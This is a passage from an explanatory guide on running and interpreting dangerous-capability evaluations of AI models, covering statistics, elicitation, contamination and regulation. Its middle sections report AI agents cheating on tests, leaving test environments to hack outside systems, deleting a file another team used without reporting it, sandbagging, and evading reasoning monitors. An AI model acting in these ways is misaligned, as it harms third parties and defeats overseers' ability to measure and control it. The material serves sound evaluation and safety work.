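The company cares about the 100 tasks because they represent a much larger set of similar tasks. Another 100 from the same set might have given a score of 9 or 16. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

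The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, works well for small counts. Let p be the model's true success rate and n the number of tasks. The observed rate typically differs from p by about one standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n), and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. The interval therefore keeps every value of p for which the observed 0.12 is that close:

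|0.12 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/100)

Squaring both sides removes the square root:

(0.12 − p)² ≤ 3.84 × p(1 − p)/100

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives a quadratic:

1.0384p² − 0.2784p + 0.0144 ≤ 0

The left side equals zero at p = 0.070 and p = 0.198, and the inequality holds between them, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 20%.

The company's threshold corresponds to a rate of 25%, which is outside the interval. If the true rate were 25%, a score of 12 or lower would occur about once in 1,000 tests, so the company has good evidence that its model is below the threshold under these test conditions. The interval does not account for a poor scaffold, leaked answers or unrealistic tasks.

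A safety framework should state whether the score itself or the upper end of the interval must stay below the threshold. With a score of 20%, the interval would run from about 13% to 29%, and the company would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

#### When the model solves nothing

A score of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of failing n separate tasks in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that remains plausible, set this chance at 5%:

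(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. A model that solved none of 100 tasks could still have a true success rate of about 3%. Bounding the rate at one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a success. The 3/n figure is a one-sided limit, so it is a little lower than the upper end of the two-sided Wilson interval, which is 3.7% for zero successes in 100 trials.

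#### When tasks are related

Both calculations assume that results on different tasks are independent. Suppose the company built its 100 tasks from 20 networks, with five tasks on each. A model that can exploit a flaw in one network will probably solve several of the tasks on that network, so the 100 results contain less information than 100 independent ones.

A common correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With five tasks per group and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 100 tasks give about as much information as 33 unrelated ones. The interval for the same 12% score widens to about 5% to 27%, which includes 25%, so the company could no longer rule out that the model is at the threshold. The company would need more networks, because writing more tasks on the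 same 20 would help little.

Running 20 tasks five times each gives a better estimate of how the model does on those 20, but it isn't equivalent to testing the model on 100 different tasks.

Uplift studies need even more data because they compare two uncertain rates. If 18 of 60 volunteers succeed with a model and 9 of 60 succeed with only a search engine, the model appears to double the success rate, from 15% to 30%. But the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from just above zero to about 30 percentage points, so 120 people are too few to tell whether the model helps a great deal or hardly at all.

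### The Code of Practice's standard of rigour

The safety and security chapter requires evaluations in a full risk assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Developers may run lighter tests that do not meet this standard while developing a model, but they cannot rely on these alone before placing it on the market. The chapter gives examples of what may show each quality and lets developers choose what suits the risk and the method.

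| Quality | What may show it under the chapter | What the company could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity: results as accurate as scientifically possible within the test | Large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, separation of test data from training data, repeated runs under varied conditions, close reading of transcripts | The interval and its assumptions, the scoring rules, the transcripts, and the reasons for changing 14 to 12 |
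| External validity: results suitable as a guide to behaviour outside the test | A description of the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is | A comparison of the practice networks with hospital networks, including the lack of staff defending them |
| Reproducibility: consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions | Successful repetition by outsiders, peer review, or secure release of data, code and methods to the AI Office | The tasks, scaffold, settings and hash, in a form that lets another team repeat the run |

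Statistical power, one of the examples for internal validity, is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose the model's true success rate is 15%, well below the 25% threshold. The upper end of the Wilson interval falls below the threshold only if the model solves 16 or fewer of the 100 tasks, which happens about two-thirds of the time. With 40 tasks, the model would have to solve four or fewer, which happens about a quarter of the time. The chapter does not set a minimum number of tasks, so a reader has to check whether the test was large enough to support the developer's claim.

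The examples for external validity are easy to satisfy, because a developer can describe every difference between its test and the real world without reducing any of them. If the developer reports that its test networks had no defenders, the AI Office still doesn't know how the model would perform against a hospital with a defended network. Only a more realistic test could reduce that uncertainty, and the developer has to decide whether its release decision depends on the answer.

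Reproducibility is often hard to judge from what test-makers publish. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, found one sound and three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. Eight is a small sample, but a developer should still check a well-known benchmark's tasks and grading before citing its score to a regulator.

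### Test questions that leak into training

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which may include test questions and their solutions. A model that has seen them may recall an answer without having the ability the question was meant to measure. People in the field call this contamination.

One sign that test tasks were in a model's training data is a much higher score on old tasks than on new ones. If a model solves 30% of the tasks that were online before its training ended, but only 5% of equally difficult tasks that experts wrote afterwards, the second figure is the better guide to its ability.

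The simplest remedy is to keep the tasks private, as the AI security company Gray Swan does with its benchmarks. Test-makers can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every test file so that developers can find the files and remove them from the training data. The European Commission's chapter mentions respecting canary strings and separating training data from test data. Canary strings don't help if someone copies a task onto another website without the string, so a team should write some new tasks for each model when the results are important.

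Contamination usually raises the score on a test of dangerous capabilities, which may lead a developer to add unnecessary safeguards. In a test of safeguards, it can hide a danger. A model that has learned to refuse 500 known harmful requests will pass a test made of those requests, but may still answer them when they are reworded.

### Cheating on the tasks

A model can also get a high score by breaking the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. When a model cheats to pass an automated check, researchers also call it reward hacking.

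In July 2026 AISI reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had tried to cheat in its hacking tests. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the test software for answers. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). The Wilson intervals for these rates are about 11% to 18% and 10% to 16%, so the results don't establish which of the two cheats more. Both rates may also be too low, because the AI monitor AISI used to find cheating may have missed some.

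Gray Swan found much larger differences in December 2026 with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

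Faisal says the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Because runs of the same scenario are related, the choice of scenarios could easily explain a gap of one or two percentage points, but not one as wide as that between 0.8% and 62.8%. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a model won't cheat in a hacking test, where it has more opportunities and the skills to use them.

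#### How much cheating can change a score

How the company counts cheating makes little difference in its test. The score is 12 out of 100 if the two runs with cheating count as failures, 14 out of 100 if they count as successes, and 12 out of 98 if the company discards them.

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, had a much worse problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. The model sometimes used early submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

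R&D World reports that the time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard rule, gave 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

The standard rule of counting cheating as failure prevents a model from getting credit for work it didn't do, but it can also understate the model's abilities. A model that cheats by breaking into the test software has shown some hacking skill, even though it failed the task. The team should report these cases separately, as evidence of the model's abilities and tendencies.

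#### Detecting and preventing it

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading the models' written reasoning also missed cases, because it often did not mention the cheating. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI now has people read the transcripts behind its published results and also uses an AI monitor. AISI warns that these methods may become less effective as models improve.

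Evaluators can also plant shortcuts in a test to see whether a model cheats. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a well-known set of programming tasks. Software can detect when a model uses a planted shortcut, so no human or AI judge is needed to recognise those cheats. The software may miss shortcuts that nobody planted, so transcript review remains necessary.

Teams should also keep test runs separate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If the company let its agents share notes across the 100 tasks, one shortcut could affect many of the results, and the tasks would no longer be independent trials.

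### Scores that do not predict real work

A model can earn a high score without cheating and still do poorly outside the test. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but neither they nor the other four models met the standard the group expects of its employees.

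Hong and colleagues had found a similar pattern in October with earlier versions of both models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which each averaged 65% on the group's marking guide. The researchers suggest that this pattern arises because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models towards particular benchmarks, and models do worse on open-ended work that needs judgement. They also warn that a score of 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to automating a job, because a manager would have rejected or sent back each of those pieces of work.

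If an attack has five stages and a model succeeds at each 70% of the time, it completes the whole attack only about 17% of the time (0.7^5), assuming the stages are independent and it gets one attempt at each. The average score per stage therefore overstates the danger from the model alone. A skilled criminal who used the model and could repair the failed stages would complete the attack much more often, so the same score may understate the danger from the two together.

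Test-makers can reduce the gap by making test tasks more like real tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, does this for paid work with its Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents do real freelance projects and people compare the results with a professional's. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The newer models also had better scaffolds, so the models themselves may account for only part of the increase.

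To test hacking, AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its design had passed a security review, and nobody had intentionally planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it. Success on this network is stronger evidence of danger to real companies than success on a puzzle with a known solution, but it is only one network. The hypothetical company could test its model on a few such networks and check whether its 100 cheaper tasks rank models in the same order. If they don't, it should reconsider the threshold of 25.

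### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

Hacking tests carry a particular risk because the team gives a capable model tools and tells it to break into computers. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The European Commission has since reportedly asked OpenAI how it contains its models.

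AISI had a less serious case in its own tests, after it set up one task incorrectly and made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's test systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems. In August, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covered another AISI report, which found that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online.

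These cases began as attempts to complete a task, so some of the remedies are the same as for cheating. A team should have a person solve every task before a model tries it, because a model that keeps trying an impossible task may go outside the task's limits. The team should also state those limits in the instructions, although AISI's results show that models may ignore them.

The computer system around the test has to provide the main protection. The team can block all outside connections by default, keep real passwords and customer data off the test machines, and use a monitor that can stop a run in progress. Live monitoring matters because reading transcripts the next day is too late to prevent a break-in, although it is soon enough to correct a score.

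Containment reduces external validity, since a real attacker would have internet access and a contained model does not. The company can partly compensate by giving the model an offline library of manuals and security research. If a test needs a live connection, the company should allow only named sites, and should stop the run and discard its score if the model contacts any other address.

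## Bringing out a model's full capability

The second developer's model solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks, well below the company's threshold of 25. The model had a simple scaffold, one attempt at each task and its usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who wanted to misuse it might be able to change all three. Testers can change them first, which can affect the score much more than chance differences in which tasks the team wrote.

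### Why a score is a lower bound

Breaking into a network during a test shows that a model can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill, or it may have misread the instructions, run out of time, been missing a tool or refused.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) turned this into two definitions. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. To test translation from French, for example, testers may tell the model to act as a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. A test can show that a model possesses a capability but can hardly ever show that it doesn't, because someone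 may later find a prompt that works.

The same point has a simple mathematical form. Let q(s) be the model's true success rate under setup s, which is one combination of prompt, tools, computing budget and training. The risk depends on the highest q(s) among all the setups a misuser could build. A team can try only some of these, and the maximum over part of a set can't exceed the maximum over the whole set:

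highest q(s) among the setups tested ≤ highest q(s) among the setups open to misusers

This applies to true rates, but a measured score can be too high if answers leaked, the model cheated, or the team reports the best of many noisy results. Suppose the company tries 20 prompts on the 100 test tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 12%. If the results vary independently, luck alone will lift the best of the 20 scores to about 18%. The company therefore chooses its prompt on separate practice tasks and runs only that prompt on the test tasks.

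Several small weaknesses in a setup can combine into a large one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates this with nine settings, such as reasoning, tools and scaffold. If each is 5% short of the best available and the losses multiply, the model shows 63% of its ability (0.95^9). If each is 10% short, it shows 39%. Real settings interact; for example, a good scaffold may make up for a poor prompt.

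### How much better methods can add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the gains from methods applied after a model's main training, using published results rather than new experiments. Gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so the paper converts each one into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a method lets a model trained with an amount of computation C match the score of an unaided model trained with C′, the gain is C′/C.

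Most of the methods improved a model as much as increasing its training computation more than fivefold would have, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. They also cost little. Teaching a model to use a web browser, for example, took about 0.01% of the original training computation, which would be about $5,000 for a model that cost $50 million to train. Many more people can therefore afford to improve a leading model than to build one.

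Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the individual estimates are rough. Researchers may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their method, and a high figure can mean that extra training does little to raise scores on that benchmark. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since built some of the methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, into their products. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much capability someone could still add to a model released in 2026.

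### Prompting

Rewriting the prompt takes little more than staff time. It corrects misunderstandings, such as when the prompt doesn't make clear what counts as success, or when the model answers in the wrong format or stops early. Teams can state the goal and rules more clearly, include a few solved examples or ask the model to plan its work in steps.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. The best prompt for last year's model may therefore work badly on this year's. The institute's checklist for staff includes setting a baseline, running a pilot study, and finding and fixing egregious failures.

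The company's staff notice in the failed transcripts that the model often stopped after one blocked route because nobody had told it that it could look for another. They correct the prompt and try several more versions. They stop when new prompts, written by different people, no longer raise the score on the practice tasks by more than chance would.

### More computation at run time

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can choose how much to allow. Allowing more reasoning corrects failures caused by answering too soon or reaching the limit before finishing.

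ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six levels of reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The nonprofit tested the model both in the setup that is standard for all models and in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup with OpenAI's memory features |
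|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, a little reasoning gave a worse score than none, so a team that tried only "none" and "low" would have wrongly concluded that reasoning hurt performance. The maximum setting was also the cheapest, at about $26,000 compared with $50,000 for no reasoning. In the other setup, scores were already close to 100%, and extra reasoning made little difference.

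A team can stop raising the allowance when doubling it no longer improves the score on practice tasks. It should also count the runs that ended because they hit a limit. If 15 of the company's 88 failures ended that way, the limit was too low and those 15 results provide little evidence about the model's skill.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

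If the model has a 12% chance of solving each of the company's tasks on each attempt, it will solve about 72% of them when given ten attempts per task (1 − 0.88^10). If it always solves 12 of the tasks and never solves the other 88, it will still solve only 12% with ten attempts. Both patterns are consistent with the company's first score, but only the first puts the model above the threshold of 25.

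Most real results lie between these extremes. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the model always solves four, solves 40 on a fifth of its attempts and never solves the other 56. It would solve an average of 12 tasks with one attempt at each and about 40 with ten.

To find out which pattern it has, the company must run each task several times. Researchers usually summarise such runs with a measure called pass@k:

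pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

- n is the number of attempts the team ran on the task.
- c is the number of those attempts that succeeded.
- k is the number of attempts the team assumes an attacker will make, which can't be larger than n.
- C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k attempts that can be drawn from the n the team ran, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a randomly chosen group has no success, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that it has at least one. If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success and the result is 1. The team calculates this for each task and averages the results.

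Suppose the model solves a task in 3 of 20 attempts. The pass@k estimate of its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 19,448/184,756, or about 89%. A simpler method is to put the observed rate of 15% into the earlier formula, which gives 80%. Over many experiments, the pass@k estimate is correct on average, while the simpler method's estimate is too low.

After 20 failures in a row on one task, the model's chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 14%, and at that rate an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 78% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker would succeed less than 5% of the time on one task, the team would need nearly 600 failures in a row. Few teams can run that many attempts on every task, so it makes sense to run some of the unsolved ones many more times.

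With enough attempts, a model can outperform a much stronger one. Davidson and colleagues compared two sizes of AlphaCode, a system that writes programs. The smaller version, generating a million candidate solutions per problem, did better than a version trained with about 100 times as much computation that generated only 1,000.

Repeated attempts can also exaggerate a danger. In a real attack, defenders may notice the first few failures and block the attacker. Ten answers are also much less useful to someone who can't tell which one is right. A captured flag confirms success, but a wrong answer to a science question may look as convincing as a right one. When success is hard to confirm, the team should give the model a way to choose its final answer and score only that answer.

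The company can stop adding attempts when the score levels off, or when it has made more attempts than an attacker could pay for or make without being caught.

### Tools and scaffolds

A model may have the knowledge to complete a task but lack the means, which better tools and a better scaffold can supply. Building them takes engineering time, but the effect can be large. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which the same model passed between 20% and 80% of 89 computer tasks, depending on the software around it.

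A scaffold can also lower a model's performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated a poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

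OpenAI had a commercial interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed a similarly large effect from OpenAI's memory features. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with those features. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also notes that the perfect score needed a special setup.

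ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard setup compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. A safety test needs the second kind of result, since customers and criminals will use whatever features come with the product. The commercial incentive is also reversed in a safety test, so a company that looks hard for the cause of a low puzzle score has much less reason to investigate a low hacking score.

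Testers may credit a model with skills that come from its scaffold. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small model, and it found all nine weaknesses that they had planted in a test program. Without the hand-built parts, the same model found none that their software could confirm. Testers can check for this by putting a weaker model into the same scaffold. If the score hardly changes, the scaffold supplies most of the skill. The result still matters if misusers can get that scaffold, but it is weak evidence of the new model's own skill.

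The company should test at least the scaffold it plans to sell and the best one available to the public. It can stop when transcripts of failed attempts no longer show the model losing track of its work or lacking a tool that an attacker would have.

### Removing refusals

A model's refusals can lower its score in the same way that filters can. Outright refusals are easy to spot, but a model may also seem to comply while making only a token effort, which scoring software will record as a lack of skill.

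The usual remedy is a helpful-only model, a version the developer trained to follow instructions but not to refuse them. Testers who can't get one may use jailbreaks, but people keep finding new jailbreaks, so Greenblatt and colleagues regard the results as another lower bound on the model's capability.

In nine of the company's failed runs, the model declined the task or stalled. The helpful-only version solves four of these nine, which raises the score from 12 to 16. The staff read the remaining failures and stop when they find no more refusals or half-hearted attempts. They also give both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty to check that the change in training hasn't damaged the model's general ability.

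Training that targets only explicit refusals can make matters worse. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that it may produce a model that underperforms without saying so.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is useful when a model has an ability that no prompt brings out. It requires good examples, computing time and access to the model's training, which outside testers often lack.

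To test how well this works, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, finding mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

On tasks with long answers, training on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject usually restored performance in others too. Recovery also worked in a small experiment with models that had hidden abilities from the start of their training, but it took two to four times as many examples.

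The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the examples came from a weak model, performance stayed below the hidden level no matter how many the researchers used. They noted that this weakened a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic had trained Claude 3 on examples from an earlier Claude. A developer may have the same problem when a model becomes better at a task than the people who write the examples.

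If testers have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer, they can reward the model for correct answers instead. This also recovered most of the ability in many cases, but it worked poorly in maths, where the model's visible performance was so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

These experiments used small models and a simple method of hiding abilities, and the researchers did not try to make them hard to recover. Naturally hidden abilities could be harder to bring out.

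Fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as bring out abilities it already has. If the company's staff train the model on 30 worked solutions and its score rises, some of the gain may come from new learning. This matters less if the company plans to publish the weights, because people who want to misuse the model could then do the same training. If the company keeps the weights private, it should report the scores from before and after fine-tuning separately. The team can stop fine-tuning when more and better examples no longer raise the score, or when the training goes beyond what someone misusing the model could manage.

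### What to record

Published research is a poor example of how to record a test's setup. Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the test took place. Of those on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on or off. A developer that cites such a paper as evidence that AI can't do something may be relying on results from an old model with its best features switched off.

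| Method | What the team should record |
|---|---|
| Prompting | The exact wording, every prompt tried and its score on the practice tasks |
| Computation at run time | The reasoning setting, the limits on time and text, the cost and how many runs hit a limit |
| Repeated attempts | The values of n and c for each task, the choice of k and whether later attempts could use information from earlier ones |
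| Tools and scaffolds | The software version, the tools, how the model's memory works and the score of a weaker model in the same scaffold |
| Removing refusals | The model version, how the developer made it and any refusals that remained |
| Fine-tuning | The source, number and quality of the examples, any overlap with the test tasks and the scores before and after |

The AI Security Institute has its researchers report failed methods as well as successful ones, which saves others from repeating the failures. The reported failures also show a regulator how hard the team tried to bring out the model's full capability.

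### What the Code of Practice requires

Under the European Commission's chapter, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in a full risk assessment. The elicitation must minimise the risk that the test understates the model's capabilities and the risk that the model deceives the testers. The chapter's examples range from prompts and scaffolds to fine-tuning and are nearly the same as the methods above.

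The work needed to match the relevant misusers, as the chapter requires, depends on who they are. According to the AI Security Institute, malicious actors differ in their skill with the methods, their knowledge of the subject and the amount of computing they can buy. Suppose the gang in the company's hospital scenario has two good programmers and $50,000, and each attempt costs $3. It could make more than 16,000 attempts on one network. The company can run all 100 tasks 20 times each for $6,000, but that gives only 20 attempts per network. To match the gang more closely, it should spend part of its budget on thousands of attempts at a few hard tasks.

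The duty to match the model's probable use covers products that the developer is planning or considering, and known uses of similar models that the developer can't rule out for its own model. A hacking test that deleted the model's reasoning after each step would therefore fall short if the developer's products kept that reasoning.

The chapter also entitles the testing team to suitable access to the model, including a helpful-only version where appropriate, and to enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs.

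Published reports vary widely in how well they meet this standard. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, compared eight developers' public documents with the standard, although not all eight had signed the code.

- Anthropic reported using extra computation, repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools, revised prompts and helpful-only versions, and linked each to particular kinds of test.
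- OpenAI reported a similar range, including 12 attempts at hacking challenges. It did not specify which tests used its helpful-only versions, scaffolds and special prompts.
- Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests, along with tools, scaffolds and varied prompts. The comparison lists no fine-tuning or helpful-only model.
- For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry reads "Not Mentioned".

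The comparison is a year old, and a company may have done work that it did not publish. Confidential model reports can contain much more. But the three detailed entries describe methods, not how the companies matched their effort to that of likely misusers, so a reader can't tell whether ten attempts were ample or far too few.

### Whether a safety margin can cover the gap

Since no team can try every way of bringing out a model's abilities, a developer might act before the model reaches the dangerous level. Davidson and colleagues recommend this safety margin because future methods may raise a model's ability after its release. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A model with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about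 65% of the time, so this rule already allowed for an attacker who tries several times.

It is hard to know how wide to make the margin. Suppose the company lowers its trigger from 25 tasks to 15. The model's first score of 12 is still below the trigger, but ten attempts would raise it to 40 in the mixed pattern described earlier. GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 37 percentage points between setups, so even a 30-point margin would have been too small. A fixed multiple is no more reliable, because the better setup multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 2.9 and GPT-6 Astra's by 1.6.

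Supporters of margins can reply that these gaps came from known methods, which a competent team would have used before adding any margin. The margin then has to cover only what nobody has discovered yet. This reply is good, but it makes the margin depend on strong elicitation, and a margin added to a weak test mostly hides the test's weakness.

Margins can also be too wide, which puts expensive restrictions on models that may be harmless. *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) calls for better measurement partly because it would reduce the need for large margins.

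A developer can base its margin on how much an earlier model's score rose after release. If the score was 20 at release and 26 with the methods available six months later, the developer has evidence that a six-point margin is too narrow for a model it plans to sell for a year. The AI Security Institute also sees elicitation experiments as a cheap way to forecast what later models will be able to do.

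The right margin also depends on whether the developer can respond to problems discovered after release. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer needs a smaller margin if it monitors how people use the model and can restrict access. A developer that has published the weights can't take them back, so it needs a wider margin from the start.

The Code of Practice requires signatories to use strong elicitation. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also include a safety margin and take possible under-elicitation into account. The chapter sets no figure for the margin, so the AI Office has to judge each developer's reasons for the margin it chose.

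### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

Most of these methods assume that the model is trying to do the task. A model that is sandbagging conceals what it can do, whether because someone trained it to or because of goals it picked up in training. Repeated attempts don't correct for this, because if the model holds back every time, c is zero for any n and the results look the same as those of a model that lacks the skill.

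Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging. They built on the 2024 password experiments and on 2025 work by Hofstätter and colleagues. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify the underperforming models.

The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, and classified one of the five models correctly. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it had classified two correctly, the same score it would have got by calling all five sandbaggers.

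Recovering the hidden ability was much easier than detecting the hiding. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the same test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but training on other kinds of task did not. The normal models sometimes improved too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding ability.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove any sandbagging. They studied only a few models, on tests with clear right answers. They also caution that a model that underperforms because of its own goals may be harder to correct than one trained to underperform.

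Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, mainly weakens tests of how the model tends to behave. It lowers scores on capability tests only if the model also does worse when it recognises the test.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports that Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

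In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* says the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. This matters for safety tests because AI company employees run most of them.

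Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Such remarks no longer appear in newer models' reasoning, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce. A developer therefore can't treat their absence as evidence that its model was unaware of the test. The developer can give the model the same tasks under several user identities and report any difference in the scores, although a model that recognises the test every time would show no difference.

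## Having outsiders test the model

In the examples so far, the developer's own staff chose the tasks, ran the model and interpreted the score. They know the model best, but their employer wants to release it. An outsider has less reason to stop testing after a low score, and may bring tasks or expertise that the developer lacks.

Developers still do most testing in-house. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and counts 68% as internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders. The same organisations recur across developers, and some receive funding from the companies whose models they help to test.

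Developers also hold the data, the logs and the model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers therefore largely control what is assessed, who assesses it, who pays and what the public sees. The value of an external evaluation depends heavily on the terms the developer and evaluator agree on before it starts.

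### Arranging an external evaluation

Suppose the company with the 100 hacking tasks wants an outside check. Its helpful-only version solved 16 tasks, and its threshold is 25.

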